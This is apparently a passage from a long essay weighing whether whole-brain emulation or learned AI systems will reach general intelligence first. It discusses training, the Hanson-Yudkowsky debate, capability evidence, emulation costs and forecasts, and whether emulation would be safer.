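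But flies are a favourable case because, as Mineault notes, their wiring is very similar from one individual to the next and largely determines what their brains do, whereas much of the function of a mammal's cortex comes from learning. A human brain model with fixed connections could not form lasting new memories. A generally intelligent copy would therefore need the rules by which synapses change, as well as the wiring and cell properties.

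This missing information may not be large. If a fly has 10,000 types of neuron, all cells of one type share the same properties, and each type needs a hundred two-byte numbers, a list of these properties would take up two megabytes. A simple list of which neurons receive the male fly's 25.6 million connections would take up about 55 megabytes. The list of properties would still be much harder to obtain, because researchers have to measure living cells of each type or learn to infer their properties from preserved tissue.

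## Learned systems as another source of complexity

The no-third-route premise is that no method other than design and copying will reach the minimum complexity for general intelligence first. Learned systems are the main challenge to this premise, because their designers write a fairly short program and training adds the rest of the complexity.

### How a short program produces a large system

A language model is a neural network that continues text. During training, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, the network receives a passage with the last word missing and has to supply it. It does this by giving a probability to every word it might choose. If the correct word gets probability *p*, the network's error, or loss, is

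loss = −log *p*,

which is zero when the network was certain and right, and grows as *p* shrinks. The training program then works out how the loss would change if it nudged each of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that helps:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂loss/∂*w*.

Here *w* is one parameter and *η* sets the size of the step. The parameters start random. After training on trillions of words, they encode grammar, facts and many skills that no programmer wrote in.

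Almost all large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of nearly identical layers. In the standard version, each layer has four tables of *d* × *d* parameters, which combine information from different words, and two tables of *d* × 4*d*, which process the result. A network with *L* layers therefore has about

*P* ≈ 12*Ld*²

parameters. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers with *d* = 768. That makes 85 million parameters, plus 39 million for its vocabulary. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers with *d* = 12,288, or about 174 billion parameters. A programmer can get from one to the other by changing little more than a few settings, though the larger model costs vastly more to train.

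Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT, which can train a model like the smallest GPT-2, has about 600 lines of code, or about 30 kilobytes. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, over 30 million times the size of nanoGPT's code.

That comparison somewhat understates how much code is needed. Karpathy's code relies on a large software library, although he also wrote a version in about 1,000 lines of C that doesn't use one. Training a model like Kimi K2 takes much more code, because engineers have to split the work across many chips, clean the data and run several further stages of training. Nobody has shown that 600 lines are enough for general intelligence. But programmers regularly write software with millions of lines, so even a long training program is well within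 what people can design.

The inequality for the brain's description length has a close counterpart here:

*K*(trained model) ≤ *K*(training program) + *K*(data) + *K*(random choices) + *c*.

The data can be enormous while the program stays small, so learned content can keep growing with hardly any increase in design complexity.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that the field should favour general methods that can use more computing power, because they are eventually the most effective by a large margin. He thought researchers kept going wrong because they planned as if computing power would stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those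 that relied on human understanding of the game. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get.

In his second lesson, Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He wanted them to build in only the methods that can "find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

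A supporter of emulation could agree with nearly all of this. Sutton accepts that a finished mind is very complex and that people should not try to write out what is in it. He recommends training instead, much as Clinton Kelly recommended evolution in 2001. Sutton also argues that the complexity comes from the outside world, so a learner can get it from there and does not need a brain to copy.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that people still supply a great deal. They choose a network's structure, prepare its data and build in insights, such as the one in convolutional networks that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks was right about that, but each such insight adds only a few lines to a program. Whether designers can find everything they need therefore depends on how many such insights general intelligence requires.

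### A few insights or a great deal of content

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this number in blog posts in late 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both. They mainly debated whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world.

At the start of their debate, Hanson listed two feasible approaches to machine intelligence that he thought he and Yudkowsky both accepted: emulation, and hand-coding based on a few big insights and many small ones. He expected emulation to take two to six decades and guessed that it would come first. Yudkowsky thought hand-coding was more likely to win. Neither treated large-scale training as a separate approach, so both began with something close to the premise that there is no third route.

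By 2011 Yudkowsky was arguing that a mind's power came mostly from its architecture rather than its content, and he considered the brain much less complicated than Windows Vista. After reviewing what cognitive science had and had not explained, he guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights. His main evidence was that chimpanzees do no science, although they have almost the same brain areas as people and many skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch. He compared the difference to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90 percent of the digits right does not partly connect the call.

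Hanson answered that people had pulled ahead by accumulating culture, which brings only small benefits until a species has enough language and social contact to support it. He compared a mind to New York City. Someone could design a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's power comes mainly from the many particular things its people do. In his view, machines were far behind because they lacked the vast knowledge and routines in human heads, which they would somehow have to inherit. He asked whether laptops would receive the contents of entire heads all at once or accumulate them slowly.

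His favourite evidence was the work of Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify itself but soon stopped finding improvements. Lenat decided it knew too little and started a project called Cyc to enter common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had been given the knowledge and still had not begun to improve itself rapidly.

If Yudkowsky was right, the design-limit premise is probably false, because human researchers could find ten insights. Hanson's view is more favourable to emulation, because a scan would transfer everything in a person's head at once, but only as long as there is no easier way to transfer that content.

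### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a blogger went back through the debate and scored the predictions that events had begun to settle.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will emulation or other AI come first? | Emulation, by a small margin | Other AI | Yudkowsky |
| Is Cyc promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
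| Does progress depend on a lot of computing power? | Largely | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes | Mostly not | Unsettled, perhaps leaning to Hanson |

The blogger gave Hanson a slight lead overall. On the first question, AI seemed well on its way while emulation looked as distant as in 2008. But both men had given very wide date ranges, so the result is only weak evidence of who had the better theory.

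The evidence on computing power was clearer. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996, but from 2012 onwards, progress came largely from training bigger networks on more powerful chips. The evidence on human knowledge was mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go without seeing any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. But GPT-4, a much more general system, learned from a large part of everything people have written.

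Readers disputed several verdicts. One would have sided with Yudkowsky on the question about sharing, because AI companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch and discard the old ones. Others pointed out that researchers can merge two networks by averaging their parameters, though this usually requires the networks to share their early training. Another reader thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning should have failed, since he had expected each skill to need its own engineering. Another doubted that language models would lead to AGI at all.

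The blogger thought that AI had improved through hundreds of small refinements, as Hanson expected. A reader replied that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in scale. The blogger and the reader may have been describing different things, since a system can take hundreds of small improvements to get working and still have a short description once somebody has tidied it up.

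Another reader imagined sending either modern chips or the 2017 paper on transformers back to 2008, and thought the paper would have helped more. A different reader noted that a trained language model can run on a laptop, so thinking takes little computing power and finding the right parameters takes much more. The blogger answered that the models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the best ones and could not keep learning. On either reader's view, most of the work lies in searching for the right design or parameters, as it did in the evolution of the brain.

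Through training, a compact design of the sort Yudkowsky expected absorbs the huge body of content that Hanson thought necessary, and neither the design nor the content required a brain scan.

### What learned systems could do by late 2026

Learned systems have since reached the frontier of some fields. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper dated 24 November, lists gold-medal performance in the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest among recent results. It also lists computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step.

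Practical work has advanced too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent, a model that can act through software, built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed human help once, after losing track of where some login details were stored.

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, defined as the time people take to do them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier chart showed this length doubling every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks, and some abilities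 were still improving exponentially.

The best emulations of the same year could not make a fly walk without added controllers. Anyone who defends the premise that there is no third route to general intelligence now has to argue that learned systems will stall before they reach it, and stay stalled while emulation closes a very large gap.

### Where they still fall short

Some evidence suggests a stall, or at least uneven progress. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 elementary problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising. The top five models solved 96 to 98 percent on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of the same problem. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with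 text.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but doubt whether success on easily verified tasks carries over to open-ended ones.

Their main evidence comes from an experiment that all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. The original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

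The agents' proposals closely resembled what the human researchers did. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

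Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and companies have since released better models than the ones used. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes, and METR found something similar. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

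AI may also perform worse in AI companies' own work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

These failures do not show that the models are too simple. Reinforcement learning has improved the models' coding and mathematics so much because a computer can check the answers, and it is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. The weakness may therefore come from a lack of feedback. AI reviewers could spot the faults in the research agents' work, but the agents still failed to act on them, which looks more like poor organisation than a shortage of complexity. Most people could not write a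 publishable research paper either, so this failure is weak evidence against human-level generality. The mistakes in counting coffee mugs are better evidence, because almost anyone can do that.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim, that further improvement can never be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they set out to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI people build in the near future can be at best a decoy.

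They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people might do in them. Her task is to find a program *A*, within some limit on its length, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is something a person might do] ≥ chance + *ε*,

where *s* is a situation drawn at random, "chance" is the score for choosing behaviours at random, and *ε* is a small margin. The theorem says that no method can do this in a feasible time as the situations become more complicated. The proof works by showing that such a method would also solve another problem, which is to tell data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than chance. Complexity theorists had already shown that this second problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems that most of them believe have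 no fast solution.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples of human behaviour could follow any pattern. Some patterns are hopeless for any learner, such as one in which the right response to each situation is an encrypted version of it, but nobody designed human behaviour to hide its rules. Guerzhoy thought a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and allow for the fact that each learning method learns some patterns much more easily than others. Legg's theorem about predictors has a similar limitation, because it too covers sequences built to defeat the learner.

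The low pass mark also means that human writing cannot be one of the hard cases, because language models already predict what people write far better than chance. A defender could answer that writing is a small part of what people do, and that a learner might fail as situations become more varied. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about human behaviour, which the theorem does not provide.

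If someone repaired the proof, it would be the best support yet for the no-third-route premise. The proof concerns how hard it is to infer a program from behaviour, and a scan avoids that inference. Researchers who plan to learn the rules for brain cells from data would still have to show that their learning problem is easier.

### A proposed upper limit

Learned systems might also fail by becoming too complex. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, start from the common neuroscience hypothesis that brains work best near the boundary between order and disorder. A brain that crosses it may have a seizure. They suggest that AI systems lack the mechanisms that keep a brain near this boundary, and so might become unstable above some critical complexity.

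They explored the idea by simulating hypothetical AI systems. A system's complexity *C* is a weighted average of its scores on *n* benchmarks:

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢPᵢ*,

where *Pᵢ* is the score on benchmark *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. While *C* is below a chosen limit, *C*(max), the scores tend to rise. Above the limit, the simulation replaces these gains with random changes, and multiplies their typical size by

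exp(1 + (*C* − *C*(max))/*C*(max)).

The equations therefore assume the instability. The simulation shows what such a limit might look like in a set of benchmark results, and Susnjak and colleagues propose a way to detect it. But the simulated systems contain no neural networks, so they provide no evidence that real models have a limit, or of where it would be. A benchmark average is also an odd measure of complexity, since a small model and one a thousand times larger count as equally complex if they get the same scores.

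Results from real models suggest the opposite, if anything. In the tests of elementary problems, the gap between solving a group of variants at least once and solving it every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points across models. The gap was under 20 points for all of the top five, so the most capable models were among the more consistent.

### Whether training is a kind of copying

Someone might defend the argument from complexity by saying that training on human writing is not a third route at all. It copies people, only from their behaviour instead of their brains. The mathematics of training gives this some support. Averaged over human text, the loss splits into two parts:

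average loss = *H*(people) + *D*(people ‖ model).

The first part is how unpredictable the text is, which training cannot change. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies with which people choose their words. It is zero only when the two match, so the goal in this stage of training is to imitate those choices.

Text also moves some of what is in people's heads into computers, which Hanson said machines would need. Nobody had to understand how the writers' brains worked, and avoiding the need for that understanding is the chief attraction of emulation. Von Neumann had expected a network built from a description of human behaviour to be much larger than the brain. Kimi K2 has about one parameter for every hundred synapses in a human brain, though it reproduces far less than the full range of human behaviour.

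Unlike a brain copy, a language model blends the writing of millions of people, and its internal processes need not match the ones that led them to write it. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a simulation of human writers than an emulation of one. The writing it learns from also leaves out much of what people know how to do.

Copying is also only one stage of training. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for getting the right answer, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, a game with clear rules, without human examples, and a new mathematical proof cannot have come from imitation alone. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes a plan by Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed to go much further and build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people.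 They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can finish learning about it, so agents must keep correcting their approximations. On that view, a large store of copied content would not make a system intelligent for long.

Calling the first stage of training "copying" would preserve the wording of the premise but not the conclusion that whole-brain emulation is preferable, because this kind of copying needs no brain scan. A scan would keep a distinct advantage only for abilities that leave little trace in what people write and that no available reward can teach. Research judgement may be one of them. A published paper describes the approach that worked and usually leaves out the dead ends, so training on papers gives a model few examples of a researcher deciding to give up and start again.

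## Whether a threshold should settle the choice of route

Even if general intelligence needs some minimum complexity and nobody knows whether designers can reach it, people choosing between emulation and brain-inspired design would still have to ask which route can work, which will succeed first and which is better to pursue. The answers can differ, because a route that would eventually work may succeed too late to matter, and the quickest route may be the most dangerous.

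### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Brain-inspired design has a 0.6 chance of producing AGI if the threshold is within designers' reach, and no chance if it is not. Emulation has a 0.2 chance in either case. Let *u* be the probability that the threshold is out of designers' reach. Emulation is the better bet only if

0.2 > 0.6(1 − *u*),

which means that *u* must be more than two thirds. Someone who thinks it 60 percent likely that people cannot design a mind should still bet on design, because emulation is so difficult in its own right.

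Whatever puts the threshold out of designers' reach, such as intricate chemistry, may cause trouble for emulation too. Suppose an unreachable threshold halves emulation's chance to 0.1. Its overall chance is then 0.2 − 0.1*u*, and the comparison becomes

0.2 − 0.1*u* > 0.6(1 − *u*),

so *u* has to be more than 0.8.

A grant can achieve more by funding the route that is less likely to succeed. In the first version of the example with *u* = 0.5, suppose that, because far fewer people already work on emulation, a grant could raise emulation's chance from 0.2 to 0.25 or design's from 0.6 to 0.61. If the only aim is for at least one route to succeed, the extra 0.05 matters only when design fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so it adds 0.035 to the chance of success. The extra 0.01 matters only when the threshold is within reach and emulation fails, which has a probability of 0.4, so it adds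 0.004. The grant therefore achieves more if it goes to emulation, although design is more likely to succeed. But if learned systems have an independent 0.9 chance of reaching AGI, both gains shrink to a tenth of these values.

### Early arguments about order and cost

The example also leaves out how long each route would take. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a reply to Kurzweil, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that copying the brain might work, but thought people could probably write a generally intelligent program sooner without imitating nature. He was developing his own AGI system at the time. Neither that system nor any other hand-designed one has achieved general intelligence, and the systems that have come closest got most of their abilities from training.

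Tim Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, argued that engineers rarely copy nature in detail. They did not learn to fly by scanning birds or to filter water by scanning kidneys. He had no objection to taking hints from the brain, but he expected other kinds of machine intelligence to arrive well before emulation. After that, he thought, few people would bother with emulation, just as few now want aeroplanes with flapping wings.

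Tyler also attacked the comparison, often made by supporters of emulation, between emulating a brain and running an old computer program on a new machine. Writing an emulator for the old machine is worthwhile because most of the complexity is in the program, which nobody has to rewrite. In a brain, he argued, most of the complexity comes from the cells and the environment, and the large-scale structure largely organises itself. The complexity of cells is a real difficulty for emulation, but his point about the environment is weaker because a scan could copy the changes experience has made to an adult's neural connections.

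In an online discussion in 2010, Tyler said he was more than 90 percent confident that engineered AI would come first because it was easier to build. One critic replied that an abacus is easier to build than Stonehenge but came later, because people have to know what to build. Another thought the comparison with flight was misleading, because an aeroplane only has to fly like a bird, while a robot butler needs to know a great deal about people. Learned systems have since weakened both replies, because their designers did not have to understand intelligence in detail and the systems picked up much of their knowledge of people from text.

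Tyler argued that emulation is hard to fund because it has no uses until it works, and that the organisations best able to pay for machine intelligence, such as search companies and hedge funds, would rather have an enormous, superhuman mind than another human-sized one. Tyler overlooked the medical and scientific uses of partial brain models, but AI companies have indeed been able to sell each improvement as they made it.

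*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates the cost of whole-brain emulation. Electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to image a human brain, at a cost of around $100 billion. A newer method expands the tissue in a gel until optical microscopes can make out synapses. With faster optics, it might take 16,000 machine-years and cost about $4 billion. Running the emulation would require the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thought would cost at least $4,000.

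### Old forecasts and the 2064 estimate

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that computers could emulate a human brain by 2025, and Markram predicted in 2009 that a human brain model would be built within ten years. Both forecasts failed. By late 2026, researchers had not fully emulated even a fruit fly, mainly because they lacked data about brains rather than computing power.

People still cite an estimate that emulation has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2064, and sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote there only that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models turn out to be detailed enough. The 2064 figure is six years younger. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, obtained it by generating 100,000 random scenarios. In each scenario, the date of emulation is

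*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)),

because emulation has to wait for whichever is last.

The date when sufficient hardware becomes affordable depends on how much detail the model needs, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and typically takes about a decade. The time needed to learn how to turn scans into working models varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg called this the hardest part to estimate.

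Among the scenarios that reached emulation, 2.4 percent did so before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. In a fifth of all the scenarios, computers never became good enough. Counting those as failures reduces the chance of emulation by 2064 to about 40 percent, assuming the scientific problems can be solved. Sandberg warned readers to be very sceptical of the predictions, since they mostly combined his own guesses.

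An earlier version of the model used different data on the price of computing and gave a median of 2059. In that version, hardware was never good enough in 51 percent of scenarios, so the overall chance of emulation by 2059 was about 25 percent. Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the model made computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040. In the later version, Sandberg accepts that such a floor is not obvious and also tries a trend without one. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about the long-term price of computing, apart from any doubts about the neuroscience.

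### Current forecasts for both routes

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes a more recent estimate by Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He called these figures optimistic and said that costs could easily be ten times higher, with the human emulation arriving 20 to 50 years later.

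Even Schons's date may be for something less than AGI. The memo's author thinks Schons means a generic human brain with fixed connections, which might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days will be hard to learn, because researchers cannot yet track these changes synapse by synapse in an intact brain. Their highest-resolution imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they can image it only once.

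Forecasts for AGI are much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing trends gave central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

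These forecasts are not very reliable either. In the same survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task would seem able to do their jobs. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has few resolved forecasts to check its methods against. But the survey took place in 2023, before much of the progress in learned systems, and its median date for a machine that outperforms people at every task is still about as early as Schons's optimistic date for emulation. For emulation to come first, AI would probably have to arrive decades later than most of these forecasts while brain research stayed on schedule.

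AGI could in turn help produce emulation sooner, in which case emulation would not have been the route to AGI. The memo's author expects advanced AI to make tracing neurons almost free, but thinks physical experiments will still be needed. Neurons grown in a dish, for example, take one to three months to mature. Learning the rules for cells might take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice another 2 to 4, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Since most of these steps have to happen in sequence, the total would be between 7 and 20 months.

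### Spillover into brain-inspired AI

Emulation research might also bring brain-inspired AI closer. Bostrom made this argument in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation. He expected a crude, distorted emulation to come before a faithful one, and he thought the research would probably spill over into "neuromorphic AI" before producing even the crude one. Neuromorphic AI borrows elements from the brain without being biologically realistic. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had raised the same possibility in 2012.

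Research on emulation therefore raises both the limit on what people can design, *d*, and the limit on what they can copy, *c*. Emulation comes first only if *c* reaches the minimum *m* before *d* does. A team trying to copy a cortex would have to learn how its cells work, how they connect and how their connections change. It might discover a useful learning rule long before it could copy a whole brain, and engineers could start using it right away.

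Someone who accepts the design-limit premise can reply that no set of principles borrowed from the brain will be enough. But the premise would then have to hold even for designers who know nearly everything needed to build an emulation.

Bostrom considered spillover from emulation research a danger because it would let people build a powerful AI with little understanding of how it worked. He preferred a more mathematical approach that would force them to understand it. So far, the spillover from brain mapping has been small. Researchers can use a fly's wiring as the starting structure for a trained network, but the leading AI systems draw very little on connectomes. Those systems reached their present abilities without the deep understanding Bostrom hoped for, so one of the main risks he associated with emulation research has appeared without that research.

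### Whether emulation would be safer

Many people who worried about AI hoped that emulation would come first. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported that the vast majority of workshop participants informally polled at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. An emulation would presumably start with human values, and people have long experience of how other people behave.

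*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists several weaknesses in this case. People would know much less about an emulation's behaviour once they had modified it. An emulation could also be accurate enough to do useful work but not to preserve the original person's values. Even with human values, it might behave badly. Tyler thought human minds too prone to anger to be safe, and he doubted that anyone would buy a cleaning robot that wanted a different career.

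The doubt about accuracy is serious because some errors might appear only gradually. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* contrasts how neurons signal from moment to moment with how they change over time. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that signalling is fairly robust. The changes over time seem easier to disrupt, since antidepressants alter how people process emotions and lack of sleep badly impairs the storage of memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore seem normal at first and slowly develop a different personality, as someone might after years on a drug. A safety test lasting a few hours could miss this change.

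Copying emulations also creates problems that do not arise with individual people. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though their close cooperation could help solve global problems.

Supporters sometimes expect emulation to bring slower change than other kinds of AI, giving people more time to respond. In Sandberg's model, this depends on which requirement is met last. If it is computing power, successful emulations of smaller animals will give people plenty of warning. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already fast enough to run huge numbers of emulations. In some of his scenarios, a million dollars would pay for billions of them from the start,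 although he was unsure how seriously to take these cases.

Emulation might also only postpone the risk from other AI. Bostrom thought that a world with emulations might later go through a second transition when someone built a more powerful artificial mind. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *r*₁ the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *r*₂ the later risk from AI in a world that already has them. Emulation first is safer only if

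1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) < *r*.

With invented values of 20 percent for *r* and 8 percent for *r*₁, the emulations would have to reduce the later risk to about 13 percent or less. They might manage this, since fast-thinking emulations could do safety research and keep up with the new AI better than people could. But they might use their speed to build the new AI sooner.

### Funding emulation as a hedge

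In 2010, a contributor to an online forum proposed funding emulation as insurance against dangerous AI. The contributor compared a world whose best scientists build an AI they believe to be friendly with one in which a thousand carefully chosen engineers, psychologists, philosophers and other people are emulated. If the scientists are wrong about their AI, nothing may be able to stop it, but if a few of the emulated people turn out to be dangerous, the others can restrain them.

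Many who replied accepted that emulations might be safer but disagreed about where money should go. One reader argued that quite a few people already worked on emulation and hardly any on making AI safe, so an extra dollar would do more good in AI safety. Others pointed out that better brain scanning might mostly speed up AI. Another objection was that emulations willing to change themselves to multiply faster would displace those that kept their human values.

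A workshop in 2011 considered the same question. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes its report, which gave the group's best guess that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The deciding reason was that faster progress on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it collected opinions. One reader asked whether the argument also applied to other AI research. It applies even more directly there, since that research leads to such machines without first requiring brain scanning.

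Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation, so extra money could make an unusually large difference to its progress. But faster progress helps only if emulation arrives in time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a very rough estimate that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million. Most of that reduction comes from futures in which governments halt AI development long enough for emulation to mature and emulations then make AI much safer.

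If AI reached a threshold that neither design nor training could pass, emulation researchers would get the same extra time without a government-enforced halt. But the stall would also hold back the dangerous AI that emulation was supposed to protect people from. The best reason to fund emulation would then be to obtain AGI at all, and emulation's supporters would have to explain why creating AGI was worth the risk.
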